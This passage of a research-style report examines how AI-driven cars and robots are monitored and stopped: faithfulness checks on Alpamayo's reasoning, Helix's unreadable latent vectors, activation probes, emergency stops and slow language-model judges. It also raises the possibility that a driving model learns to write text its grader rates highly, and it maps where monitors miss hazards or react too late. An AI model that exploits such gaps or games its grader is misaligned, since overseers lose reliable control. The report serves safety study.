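These monitors also rely on the explanation being correct. If Alpamayo writes that the road is clear and plans a path into a pedestrian, the explanation and the path still match. TRUST could catch the false statement, so a car might need both kinds of check, which would take more computing time.

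### Corrections that come too late

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* notes that a correct driving decision can still be unsafe if it comes too late. With TRUST, Alpamayo took 2.27 seconds per step on an NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre processor. At 40 mph, a car covers about 41 metres in that time. In the worst case, a child enters the road just after a step begins, and the car travels for two steps, about 81 metres, before its plan accounts for the child.

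TRUST accounts for less than half of the 2.27 seconds. Karnik and colleagues report that steering adds about 81% to the computing time, which implies that Alpamayo alone takes about 1.25 seconds on their set-up. NVIDIA reports only 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in road tests, so a carefully tuned system could be much faster. If steering still added 81%, each step would take about 180 milliseconds.

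The judges that compare text with paths have a similar problem. Alpamayo makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds in Yu and colleagues' set-up, so DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could check only about one plan in 38. That may be enough to catch a persistent error, such as mistaking which lane leads to the exit, because successive plans overlap. It would be too slow if a cyclist fell in front of the car, so the car still needs a fast check that doesn't depend on written reasoning, such as Volvo's emergency braking.

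### Whether training for faithfulness helps

Alpamayo 1.5 received extra reinforcement learning to make its actions match its reasoning. In VLADriveBench, replacing its text had three to five times as much effect as it did for the previous model, Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues also found that it responded more consistently to changes in meaning. However, the newer model also has a stronger planner and more training data, so the extra training may not explain all of the improvement. DeepThinkVLA's training had a similar aim, but its text still had little effect on its gripper.

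In a study by Foutter and colleagues, a person compared 200 pairs of explanations from Alpamayo models with and without reinforcement learning. The driving path often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not a reliable sign of better reasoning.

They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge five links in the reasoning. It checks whether:

- the description fits the camera images
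- the justification follows from the description
- the decision follows from the justification
- the path carries out the decision
- the path fits the justification

They used its scores as a reward when training their own driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error was slightly larger, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

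The improvement is large, but Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and graded the results. The driving model may therefore partly have learned to write text that Gemini rates highly, even though Gemini agreed well with human judges in a separate check. Foutter and colleagues also did not test whether the text produced the path, as VLADriveBench does by replacing the model's reasoning.

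Instead, they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 camera images. Their model's text and path were both suitable in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. Neither model handled these hazards well, though the images were artificial and unlike anything in their training.

Any gains in faithfulness would also have to carry over to the model in the car. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the published Alpamayo models run in data centres and serve as teachers for smaller models that run in vehicles. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. A small model can learn to copy its teacher's paths without learning to base them on the text. If it learns only the paths, an overseer will have no text to read. Carmakers would therefore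 need to repeat the replacement tests on the model that drives the car.

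## Figure's humanoid: overseeing layers that communicate without words

An overseer can read Alpamayo's written reasoning, but many robots produce no such text. The Californian company Figure builds humanoid robots for factories and homes and controls them with a model called Helix. Helix's planner sends its controller a latent vector instead of text, so an overseer has to detect problems some other way and then stop a robot that can fall over.

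### Two layers, then three

The original Helix (2025) controlled only the upper body. It had two networks, which ran side by side on separate processors inside the robot. Figure describes the process as follows:

1. System 2, the planner, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command in ordinary language.
2. Seven to nine times a second, it writes a new latent vector to shared memory.
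3. System 1, a controller with 80 million parameters, combines the latest vector with the latest image and sets targets for the hands, torso and head 200 times a second.

System 1 therefore acts about 22 to 29 times on each vector. Because it has its own view of the scene, it can adjust to a moving object without waiting for System 2. That view could also let it bypass the plan, as the controller that Xie and colleagues built did with its waypoints. But Helix's System 1 never receives the command, so the vector is its only source of information about which of several objects to pick up. The robots could find a toy cactus when told to "Pick up the desert item", which suggests that System 1 uses the vector, at least when the scene allows several tasks.

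Helix 02 (2026) controls the whole body and adds a third network, System 0, to keep the robot balanced. System 1 now also uses cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips, and it sets targets for every joint. System 0 sends 1,000 motor commands a second, about five for each target. Figure has not given System 2's speed in Helix 02. If it still runs at 7 to 9 Hz, System 0 sends roughly 110 to 140 commands for each vector from System 2.

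Figure says System 0 has 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company trained it in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement. In a demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. Engineers can review hand-written code line by line, but must judge a network like System 0 mainly by testing it, which matters for oversight because a safe stop depends on balance.

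### What an overseer could read

| Connection | Signal | Updates per second | What an overseer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to System 2 | command in words | whenever someone gives one | whether the request is acceptable |
| System 2 to System 1 | latent vector | 7 to 9 in Helix, unpublished for Helix 02 | nothing without a trained decoder |
| System 1 to System 0 | joint targets | 200 | speed, reach and, with separate sensors, collisions |
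| System 0 to motors | motor commands | 1,000 | limits on force and speed |

The vector is unreadable because Figure trained both networks together, using System 1's errors to adjust System 2 through the vector. Training therefore favoured whatever numbers helped System 1 move correctly, whether or not a person could interpret them.

An overseer that blocked a suspicious vector would also need to replace it. System 1 uses the most recent vector in memory, so if the overseer only withheld the new vector, the robot would continue acting on the previous one. The replacement would have to make the robot hold still, and the overseer would need tests showing that it did.

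The original System 1 produces one readable signal, an estimate of how much of the task is complete. Figure uses it to recognise when a behaviour has finished so the next can begin. An overseer could compare this estimate with the time elapsed, but the estimate comes from the network being overseen.

Neither announcement describes a monitor on any of these signals or a way to stop the robot. Figure may have both but not have published them. It evidently had people ready to step in when it tested a newer version, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes where the robot had not trained. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The success rate alone doesn't show how many of the 183 failures involved an intervention.

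### Predicting failure from internal activations

Outsiders can't inspect Helix's internal signals, but researchers can inspect those of open models such as π0.5. As a network processes an image, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A small program called a probe can learn to estimate from these activations, for example, whether the robot is about to fail.

SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts. At each moment, it uses the activations to score how likely the attempt is to fail. One version, SAFE-LSTM, also keeps a memory of earlier moments. Recordings of failures can be expensive to collect, and some failures are too dangerous to stage with a real robot.

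Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, avoid this by learning only from successes. Their probe estimates the share of the task that remains. During training, a successful attempt that lasts $T$ seconds supplies its own labels, because the share remaining after $t$ seconds is $1 - t/T$. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to obtain an estimate $\hat\zeta$. It raises an alarm when

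$$\hat\zeta - \left(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\right) > \delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of a successful attempt and $\delta$ is a threshold. Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of it should remain. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the robot is behind by 0.35, and a threshold of 0.3 would trigger the alarm. The probe ignores robots that are ahead of schedule.

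Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitors on 600 simulated attempts by π0.5 at six tasks. Half of the attempts failed. They measured accuracy as the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the probes with two versions of SAFE and with Robometer, a separate vision-language model that estimates progress from video. The columns for failures caught use a threshold at which 5% of successful attempts trigger a false alarm.

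| Monitor | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Accuracy, new tasks | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 19% | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.896 | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.859 | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, retrained on these tasks | 0.922 | not tested | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

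The probe does almost as well as SAFE, even though it was trained without any failed attempts. It is also about 20,000 times as fast as Robometer, because π0.5 has already computed the activations. These results are good evidence that a monitor can get useful information from wordless signals.

They are less encouraging about stopping a robot in time. The probe caught none of the failures in the first quarter of an attempt, and SAFE-LSTM caught 11%. On average, the probe raised its alarm 60% of the way through, compared with 53% for SAFE-LSTM and 75% for SAFE-MLP. These times count from the start of the attempt, not from when things went wrong, so we can't tell from them how much warning an overseer would get.

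A more detailed test scored the monitors at each moment of an attempt. The researchers marked by hand when each failure occurred and counted every later moment as failed. The probe scored 0.788 and SAFE-MLP 0.894. But a monitor can score well by detecting that a glass has already fallen, which is useful for calling someone to clean up but too late to prevent the fall.

Many of the alarms would also be false if the robot usually succeeded. Suppose it fails in 10 of 100 attempts. With the same threshold, the probe would catch about six failures and raise four or five false alarms in the 90 successes, so about two alarms in five would be false. That might be acceptable if each alarm made the robot pause and ask for help, but not if each one triggered an emergency stop.

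### New tasks and a physical arm

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the monitors on 120 attempts by a physical robot arm, 20 for each of six tasks. Scored moment by moment, the probe reached 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets and 0.87 for stacking blocks. It scored only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, because it usually gave successful moments higher failure scores than failed ones. The researchers suggest that spilled beans occupy so little of the image that the activations hardly change. They report an average of 0.78 for the probe, although its six task scores average 0.72.

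They then trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, in every combination. On these new tasks, the probe averaged 0.81, compared with 0.60 for SAFE-MLP and 0.51 for SAFE-LSTM. Oddly, the probe's score for coffee beans rose to 0.84 when it had not trained on that task. A change that large suggests results for single tasks are unstable, though 20 attempts are too few to be sure.

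The tasks were new only to the monitors, because π0.5 had trained on all of them. A household robot would also face tasks its own model had not trained on, and the model's activations might then be unlike any the monitor was trained on.

### What a progress alarm would miss on a humanoid

The researchers read activations only from π0.5's vision-language part, not from the part that generates its movements. Helix's nearest equivalent to the vision-language part is System 2. A probe there could detect that the robot had picked up nothing, but it would miss a slip that began in System 1 or System 0 until System 2 received a new image showing the slip. Probing System 1 as well might help, though Bhardwaj and colleagues leave that kind of test for future work.

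A larger problem is that a robot can make progress while acting unsafely. It can knock a child over with its elbow and still put the plates away on time, while a robot that waits for the child to pass will fall behind schedule and may set off the alarm. The usual length of a task is also harder to define in a home, where toys may lie in one corner or all over the floor.

According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, earlier researchers had extracted the position of the gripper and the state of objects from VLA activations. Figure could try to train a similarly specific probe to read from the latent vector which object System 2 has selected, then compare the result with the command. It would also need to replace the vector and check that the robot reached for a different object, because a probe can find information that the controller doesn't use.

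None of this would replace a fast check on joint targets, which could detect an elbow moving towards a child regardless of the robot's goal.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Whatever detects a problem, the robot has to stop, and cutting power to a standing humanoid could make it fall. On Helix 02, a controlled stop would have to leave System 0 running and replace System 1's targets with ones for a stable posture.

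Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should approve an end state for every action because stopping halfway can create new risks. Engineers should also withdraw permission at random moments, compare what the robot does with the approved plan, and record how long the order takes to reach the motors. This applies even when nothing is broken and no one is in danger, since a robot can move safely while doing something that nobody authorised.

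A humanoid could end in a balanced stand, like the one Ding and colleagues used, which is relatively quick but needs working software. Crouching or sitting down before switching off would take longer, but the robot could then remain safe without power. The hands also need a plan, because holding still prolongs the harm if the robot is gripping someone's arm, and letting go causes harm if it is carrying a hot pan.

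These end states also depend on System 0, which is a learned network and so isn't the simple, proven backup that a Simplex design requires. If System 0 fails, the remaining option may be to cut the power and let the robot fall. People then need to be far enough away that it can't land on them.

ISO 25785-1 is a planned international standard for robots that have to balance actively. NVIDIA describes itself as an active contributor, which implies that the standard was still being written when it launched its safety platform, Halos for Robotics. Without a finished standard, manufacturers have to make their own case that a standing or crouching robot counts as safely stopped.

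### Allegations about Figure's emergency stop

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also alleges that it rejected several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly. He says he warned executives that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

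Some of the allegations concern the means of stopping a robot. DDG's summary of the complaint lists a written recommendation that Figure maintain a certified emergency-stop system. The complaint also alleges that Figure removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance, without approval from safety staff, and had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* gives further allegations, including that Figure removed or downgraded its emergency-stop certification, that employees stood near robots without reliable stop controls, and that a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

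Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods", according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. Gruendel says in the complaint that the reason Figure gave him for his dismissal on 2 September 2025 was a "change in direction". According to Modern Robotics & A.I., no court had tested the claims at trial as of early December 2026.

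The robots may have had a working stop button even if the claim about certification is true. Certification would give outsiders evidence that the button still works when a part fails. Gruendel also left before Figure unveiled its current robot, Figure 03, in October 2025. The company has since retired the previous model, as announced in Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026). His allegations may therefore not describe its current robots, though a trial could reveal details about their stop systems that Figure has not published.

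### Stop logic on separate hardware

Halos for Robotics addresses one part of the problem, which is how to keep the decision to stop separate from the AI that drives the robot. It runs on the IGX Thor computer, which contains a small processor called a safety island. The island has its own power, clocks and connections, so it can keep running if the main AI software crashes. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building Halos into its system for detecting people. NVIDIA is an investor in Figure but doesn't name it among Halos users in its launch post.

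NVIDIA has also published a design that places the overseer's cameras outside the robot, around the workplace:

1. AI software tracks people and machines in the camera images and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A second program looks for conditions that make the images unreliable, such as a blocked camera or failing lights.
3. A third program combines reports from several cameras and discards any that are uncertain or out of date.
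4. A set of fixed rules on the safety island decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or mute its onboard protection.

Muting means temporarily switching off the protective functions that use the robot's own sensors. NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its sensors can mistake the cargo and the trailer walls for obstacles and slow it to a crawl or stop it. When the outside cameras show that the forklift is in the trailer and no workers are in the loading area, the safety island mutes the onboard protection. It restores the protection if a worker enters or the cameras become unreliable. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the safety concept.

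This is more careful than Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because Halos restores the protection when conditions change. But while the protection is muted, the outside cameras may be the only thing protecting a person near the forklift. All the cameras could be working and still miss a worker hidden behind a stack of boxes. The safety island would then apply its rules correctly to a false report that the area was clear.

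If the message reporting that a worker has entered arrives late, the third program may discard it. The safety island would then have to restore protection because recent reports are missing, much as Ding and colleagues' robot stopped when its safety signal disappeared. NVIDIA's second program checks for lost connections, and developers can change the rules for late messages, so each installation needs its own tests.

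NVIDIA's launch post gives no response time for the whole chain. If the chain took half a second, a forklift moving at 2 m/s would travel a metre before its protection came back, and it would still have to brake. Developers can allow for this by making the marked area larger, but the protection would then come back more often.

Isolating the stop decision solves less of the problem on a humanoid than on a forklift, which can brake and stay upright. The safety island could send a correct stop signal, but another program would still have to bring the robot to a balanced stand. If that program runs on the main computer, a crash there could disable it even if the stop logic still works. A manufacturer would have to isolate the balance controller as well, or keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

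## AESOP: keeping fallbacks reachable while a slow monitor decides

A monitor with a single response, such as stopping the robot, can act as soon as it detects a problem. Choosing between several responses takes longer. If something blocks a delivery drone's landing pad, the drone could land in a field, hover or carry on, and a language model may need several seconds to judge which is best. The drone keeps flying while the model decides, and may be too far from the field to land there when the answer arrives. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that changes how the robot moves during those seconds so that its fallbacks stay within reach.

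### A fast detector and a slow judge

AESOP splits monitoring between a fast program that notices unusual scenes and a language model that judges whether they matter. On a drone, it works as follows:

1. An object detector lists what the camera sees, for instance another drone on the landing pad.
2. A small language model turns that description into an embedding.
3. The detector compares the embedding with stored ones from earlier flights in which nothing went wrong. If none is similar enough, it raises an alarm.
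4. The alarm sends the description to a large language model, which reasons in writing and chooses either to continue or to use one of the available fallbacks.
5. Until the answer arrives, the motion planner keeps those fallbacks reachable.

The detector needs only records of normal operation, not examples of accidents. But it can't distinguish harmless surprises from dangerous ones, so a keyboard lying on the ground also sets it off.

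### Planning several futures at once

The motion planner uses model predictive control. It predicts the drone's next state from the current state $x_k$ and the command $u_k$, using a model $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$. It then searches for the series of commands that brings the drone closest to its destination over the next few seconds without breaking limits on speed or position. The drone carries out only the first command. The planner then plans again from the drone's measured state, so small prediction errors don't build up over the flight.

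AESOP plans several trajectories in the same calculation. The nominal one heads for the destination. Each of the others ends in a recovery region, such as a landing site, before the planning period runs out. Two rules tie them together:

$$u^i_0 = u^0_0 \quad \text{for every fallback } i$$

$$u^i_k = u^j_k \quad \text{for every pair of fallbacks } i, j \text{ during the first } K \text{ steps}$$

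Here $u^0$ is the nominal series of commands, $u^i$ is the series that leads to fallback $i$, and $K$ is the longest time the language model may take.

Under the first rule, the next command must be the first step of both the nominal trajectory to the destination and every recovery trajectory. After carrying it out, the drone can still follow any of the recovery trajectories. The nominal trajectory can diverge from them after that step, so normal flight changes little.

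The second rule matters after an alarm, when the drone follows the steps that the recovery trajectories share while $K$ counts down. The trajectories separate only once the language model has had time to answer, so the drone keeps its recovery options open until then.

AESOP's fallbacks must still work after the monitor's delay. This is stricter than staying inside the recoverable set, which requires only that one backup would work if it started now.

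### Why the drone slows down

Suppose a drone is flying at 4 m/s when an alarm sounds. A field lies 4 metres behind it and a car park 22 metres ahead. The drone can speed up or brake at 2 m/s². The language model needs two seconds to decide, and the drone must stop over one of the sites within 8 seconds of the alarm.

| During the two-second judgement | Time to reach the field | Time to reach the car park |
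|---|---|---|
| Keeps flying at 4 m/s | 9.7 s | 6 s |
| Brakes to a standstill | 6 s | 8 s |

If the drone keeps its speed, it is 12 metres from the field and still moving away when the answer arrives, so it misses the limit by 1.7 seconds. If it brakes, it stops 4 metres past the point where the alarm sounded and can reach either site, though it can only just reach the car park. If the language model chooses the field, the drone loses nothing by braking, because it had to brake anyway to turn round.

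If the language model took three seconds to reach a judgement, the drone could not keep both sites within reach. It would have five seconds left, enough to cover at most 12.5 metres from a standstill, but the sites are 26 metres apart, so one is always at least 13 metres away. Already moving towards one site would reduce the drone's reach towards the other by more than it extended its reach towards the first. The planner would therefore have to give up one site before the language model returned its judgement, so a slower judgement also leaves fewer options to choose from.

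### What the guarantee assumes

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can reach at least one fallback at the start, it can always reach at least one afterwards, and the drone never breaks its speed and position limits. If the language model chooses a fallback after an alarm, the drone arrives there within one planning period of the alarm and can stay.

The proof doesn't cover whether the language model chooses well. It assumes that the drone moves exactly as the model predicts, that it can remain in each recovery region indefinitely, and that the answer arrives within $K$. Even a holding zone meets the second assumption only until the drone's battery runs out.

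The limit on delay is the hardest assumption to satisfy. To set it, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo over the internet. The answers took 3.1 seconds on average, and the team set $K$ to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of them, so about one answer in twenty would arrive too late for the guarantee to hold. No answer was late during the flights, but the team flew only a few. They do not specify what the drone should do if an answer fails to arrive in time.

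*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) removes the need for a limit by calculating a braking deadline as the robot moves. A wheeled robot follows its old plan while a language model reasons. A separate program repeatedly calculates the last moment the robot could still brake without coming too close to a wall or a pedestrian, and the robot brakes at that moment whether or not it has an answer. This matters for models that run on the robot itself. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B took 26 to 92 seconds on average to reason, depending on the task and on what else the computer was doing.

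In Iqbal's simulations, waiting for full reasoning cut wrong decisions from 25% to 1% when the model had to interpret a corridor sign, and from 37% to 2% for delivery requests. But braking is the only fallback that the clock keeps available. AESOP can keep several fallbacks available to choose from for a few seconds.

### What the tests measured

The clearest evidence for AESOP's planner comes from 500 simulated flights in which a hazard appeared at a random moment and the language model took up to 1.5 seconds to choose a fallback. With AESOP, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. It did so 23% of the time with a planner that kept fallbacks open but ignored the delay, and 15% of the time with one that began looking for a route only after the model answered. Success meant reaching the chosen site, even if it was the wrong choice, so the 100% doesn't measure the language model's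 judgement.

Sinha and colleagues tested the models' judgement separately, by asking them to distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones in written descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter. The times in the table come from the experiments with the real drone, which used differently worded queries.

| Language model, reasoning in writing | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies treated as dangerous | Average time |
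|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

The better judge took six times as long, and on average it would have answered after the real drone's 10-second planning period had ended. The team used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. These models are old now, and a current one would probably judge better in the same time, but calls to a remote model haven't necessarily become faster. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) reports that 27 calls to a model that schedules computing tasks for vehicles took 3.0 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 4.3 seconds.

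A version of the fast detector with 110 million parameters correctly classified 93% of the air-taxi descriptions as normal or anomalous, compared with 86% for GPT-4 when it wrote out its reasoning. The fast detector takes 0.028 seconds per description, and the object detector adds 0.025 seconds. On the real drone, the full system worked in each published scenario. The drone diverted to a second landing pad when another drone occupied the first, went to a holding zone when both were occupied, and slowed down for the keyboard before landing as planned. There were too few demonstrations to estimate a failure rate.

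### Doing the slow thinking before the alarm

A year later, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) introduced FORTRESS, a system that does most of the slow work before the alarm. Three of its authors had also worked on AESOP. AESOP sends the drone to regions that engineers have marked out in advance and doesn't consider what lies on the way. FORTRESS finds landing sites itself and avoids places that are dangerous because of what is happening there.

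During normal flight, a vision-language model picks out possible landing sites in the camera image, which takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature", in 4 to 16 seconds. The drone stores both. After an alarm, a fast program checks whether the description of each nearby place is unusually close in meaning to one of the listed dangers. That takes 0.011 seconds, and finding a safe path takes another 1.28 seconds.

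The method can distinguish a ladder from a person on a ladder without having seen an accident involving either. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version averaged 90% accuracy across safe and unsafe descriptions. Asking the reasoning model o3-mini directly gave 87%, but each answer took about three seconds. Versions using two other embedding models scored only 73% and 66%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of embedding model.

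In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of attempts. It failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. An adapted version of AESOP flew into hazards such as a rooftop party because its planner avoided only collisions.

FORTRESS looks for a path only after the alarm, so it doesn't ensure beforehand that one exists. A drone at 5 m/s also covers more than 6 metres while the planner works. The stored sites can go out of date, so the drone keeps checking for objects on the way and picks another roof if it has to. Adding AESOP's shared opening steps would deal with part of this, if the planner could handle a changing list of sites.

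Preparing ahead can also make a machine more cautious. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) describes a driving system in which a language model chooses among forecasts prepared in advance. When the forecasts covered more time, the language model's delay no longer held up the car, but the car was acting on older choices and drove more cautiously. Its average speed fell from 73.4 km/h at the shortest setting to 50.0 km/h at the longest. There were no collisions at any setting, so in these tests the longer forecasts slowed the car without making it measurably safer.

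### A fast model that can stop the robot

In AESOP, the fast detector can only change how the drone flies while the slow monitor decides. HD-Guard, a system for household robots described in *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), lets its fast model stop the robot. This vision-language model, with 9 billion parameters, labels video frames green, yellow or red. Green lets the robot continue, red stops it at once, and yellow sends the scene to a larger model with 30 billion parameters, which reasons about it in writing. Meanwhile, the fast model keeps watching and can still stop the robot.

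That is an improvement on AESOP, whose published algorithm runs no new anomaly check until the language model has answered. If a child ran onto the landing site during those seconds, neither of AESOP's monitors would react. But HD-Guard has no equivalent of AESOP's planner, so after a yellow label the robot continues what it was doing until one of the models flags a danger.

Pu and colleagues tested it on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household hazards. They marked when each danger became visible and when it could no longer be averted. They set the deadline for intervening at 200 milliseconds before the danger could no longer be averted.

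| When HD-Guard raised the alarm | Share of videos |
|---|---|
| Before the danger began | 25% |
| In time | 15% |
| After the deadline, but before the point of no return | 12% |
| After the point of no return | 16% |
| Missed | 32% |

The last row apparently includes alarms that came after the impact, because HD-Guard flagged 87% of the videos at some point. One rival model raised the alarm in time in 22% of videos, but too early in 54%. Every video contained a hazard, so the test can't measure how often the system would stop a robot during an hour of safe housework.

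HD-Guard took 3.10 seconds on average to respond. Its fast model alone took 3.07 seconds, which would be too slow for a knife sliding off a counter. The alarm times in the table also appear to be the moments the models marked in the video, with the computing delay measured separately. Pu and colleagues argue that the system tends to react 2.4 seconds early, which offsets most of the delay. But this only helps when the early reaction and the delay happen to match, and an alarm raised before any danger exists is still a false alarm.

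### A small critic that decides when to replan

*Critic in the Loop* (Yi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller fast model, with about 0.2 billion parameters. The model estimates the arm's progress about 20 times a second and calls the planner in three cases: the arm has finished a step, an accident has happened, or the arm has made no progress for 180 frames (about nine seconds). In the last case, the arm first returns to its starting position. The system throws away the remaining actions whenever it calls the planner, so the arm doesn't continue with an outdated chunk.

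In ten trials per task on a real two-armed robot, this helped most where the robot would otherwise have got stuck. With a cup on an unfamiliar side of the table, the robot succeeded seven times, compared with once for a version that made a new plan for every chunk. When someone knocked a cup over, it succeeded seven times compared with five, too small a difference to rule out chance.

The critic makes the robot more capable but offers little protection. Like the progress probes on π0.5, it may detect an accident only after it happens, and it then triggers a new plan from the same planner. It was also trained on recordings of the kind of accident the researchers staged, so it may not detect other kinds.

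*DynaHarness* (2026) describes a stricter division of authority, in which the slow model only recommends what to do next. A fast program, running twice a second, decides whether to follow each recommendation. It also attaches a step limit and an expiry to each command, so the robot can't act on old advice for long.

### How the speeds compare

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, monitors that reason about what they see run roughly one check a second, while fast physical safeguards run about 100. The reasoning monitors in this section check less often than once a second.

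| System | Fast part | Slow part | Robot's behaviour during the slow part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | 0.05 s per check | 3.1 s | keeps its fallbacks reachable |
| FORTRESS | 0.011 s to check, 1.28 s to plan | 4 to 16 s, before any alarm | continues its task |
| HD-Guard | 3.07 s | 3.10 s for the whole system | continues unless the fast model calls red |
| Critic in the Loop | 0.05 s per check | not given | has no actions left to carry out |
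| Staleness deadlines | none, uses a clock | 26 to 92 s | continues until the deadline, then brakes |

A faster language model would help all of them, but AESOP and the staleness deadlines depend on it least because they meet the timing condition by changing what the robot does while it waits.

### Anomalies that never reach the judge

The slow judge receives only what the fast detector passes on, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a hazard that the detector missed. If the detector catches 95% of hazards and the judge recognises 89% of those, the pair catches about 85%, assuming that their errors are unrelated.

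A detector that compares descriptions of scenes can barely detect some kinds of hazard. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) tested AESOP on a real robotic crane in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*. In 160 of 240 runs, something struck the load or its cable, or one of the motors lost power. They scored how well the alarms matched the faults, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random signal gets 0.17. With precise motion tracking, AESOP scored 0.47 and a physics simulation of the crane scored 0.77. With cameras alone, AESOP scored 0.24. The test is harsh, because Sinha and colleagues built AESOP for unusual scenes, not for worn motors. Still, a robot that relied on AESOP alone would have little protection against a failing joint, because a weak motor barely changes the camera image.

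Poor object detection also causes misses. In a driving simulator, a detector built on a 7-billion-parameter model reached 94% accuracy when the researchers corrected the list of objects, but only 70% with the object detector's uncorrected list. The simulated images were unlike the photographs the object detector was trained on, which probably made the gap larger than it would be on a real road.

False alarms are less harmful than misses, but each one slows the robot while the language model decides, and the delays accumulate. AESOP's usual threshold is set to flag about one normal observation in twenty. On routes that the car hadn't driven before, the same 7-billion-parameter detector flagged 19% of normal scenes, and a version that worked directly from images flagged 57%. A harmless object can also set off the alarm again after the language model has cleared it, and Sinha and colleagues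 suggest that future versions should learn from the model's earlier decisions.

### When no fallback can wait

AESOP's proof treats a recovery region as safe if the robot can stay there, but people may still walk into it. In Iqbal's simulations, the robot never hit anyone while it was moving, but in 23% of missions pedestrians walked into it after it had stopped. This rose to 32% when the language model ran live on the robot's computer. Iqbal programmed the pedestrians never to give way, so real people would do better, though a stationary robot would still be an obstacle in a 3-metre corridor.

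AESOP gains time by slowing the drone, which works because the drone's own speed carries it away from its landing sites. In other tasks, there is no fallback to keep reachable. A glass that slips off a table, for example, reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds however slowly the robot moves. Any slow judgement about how the robot handles the glass has to come before the robot starts, as with RoboGuard's check of the plan.
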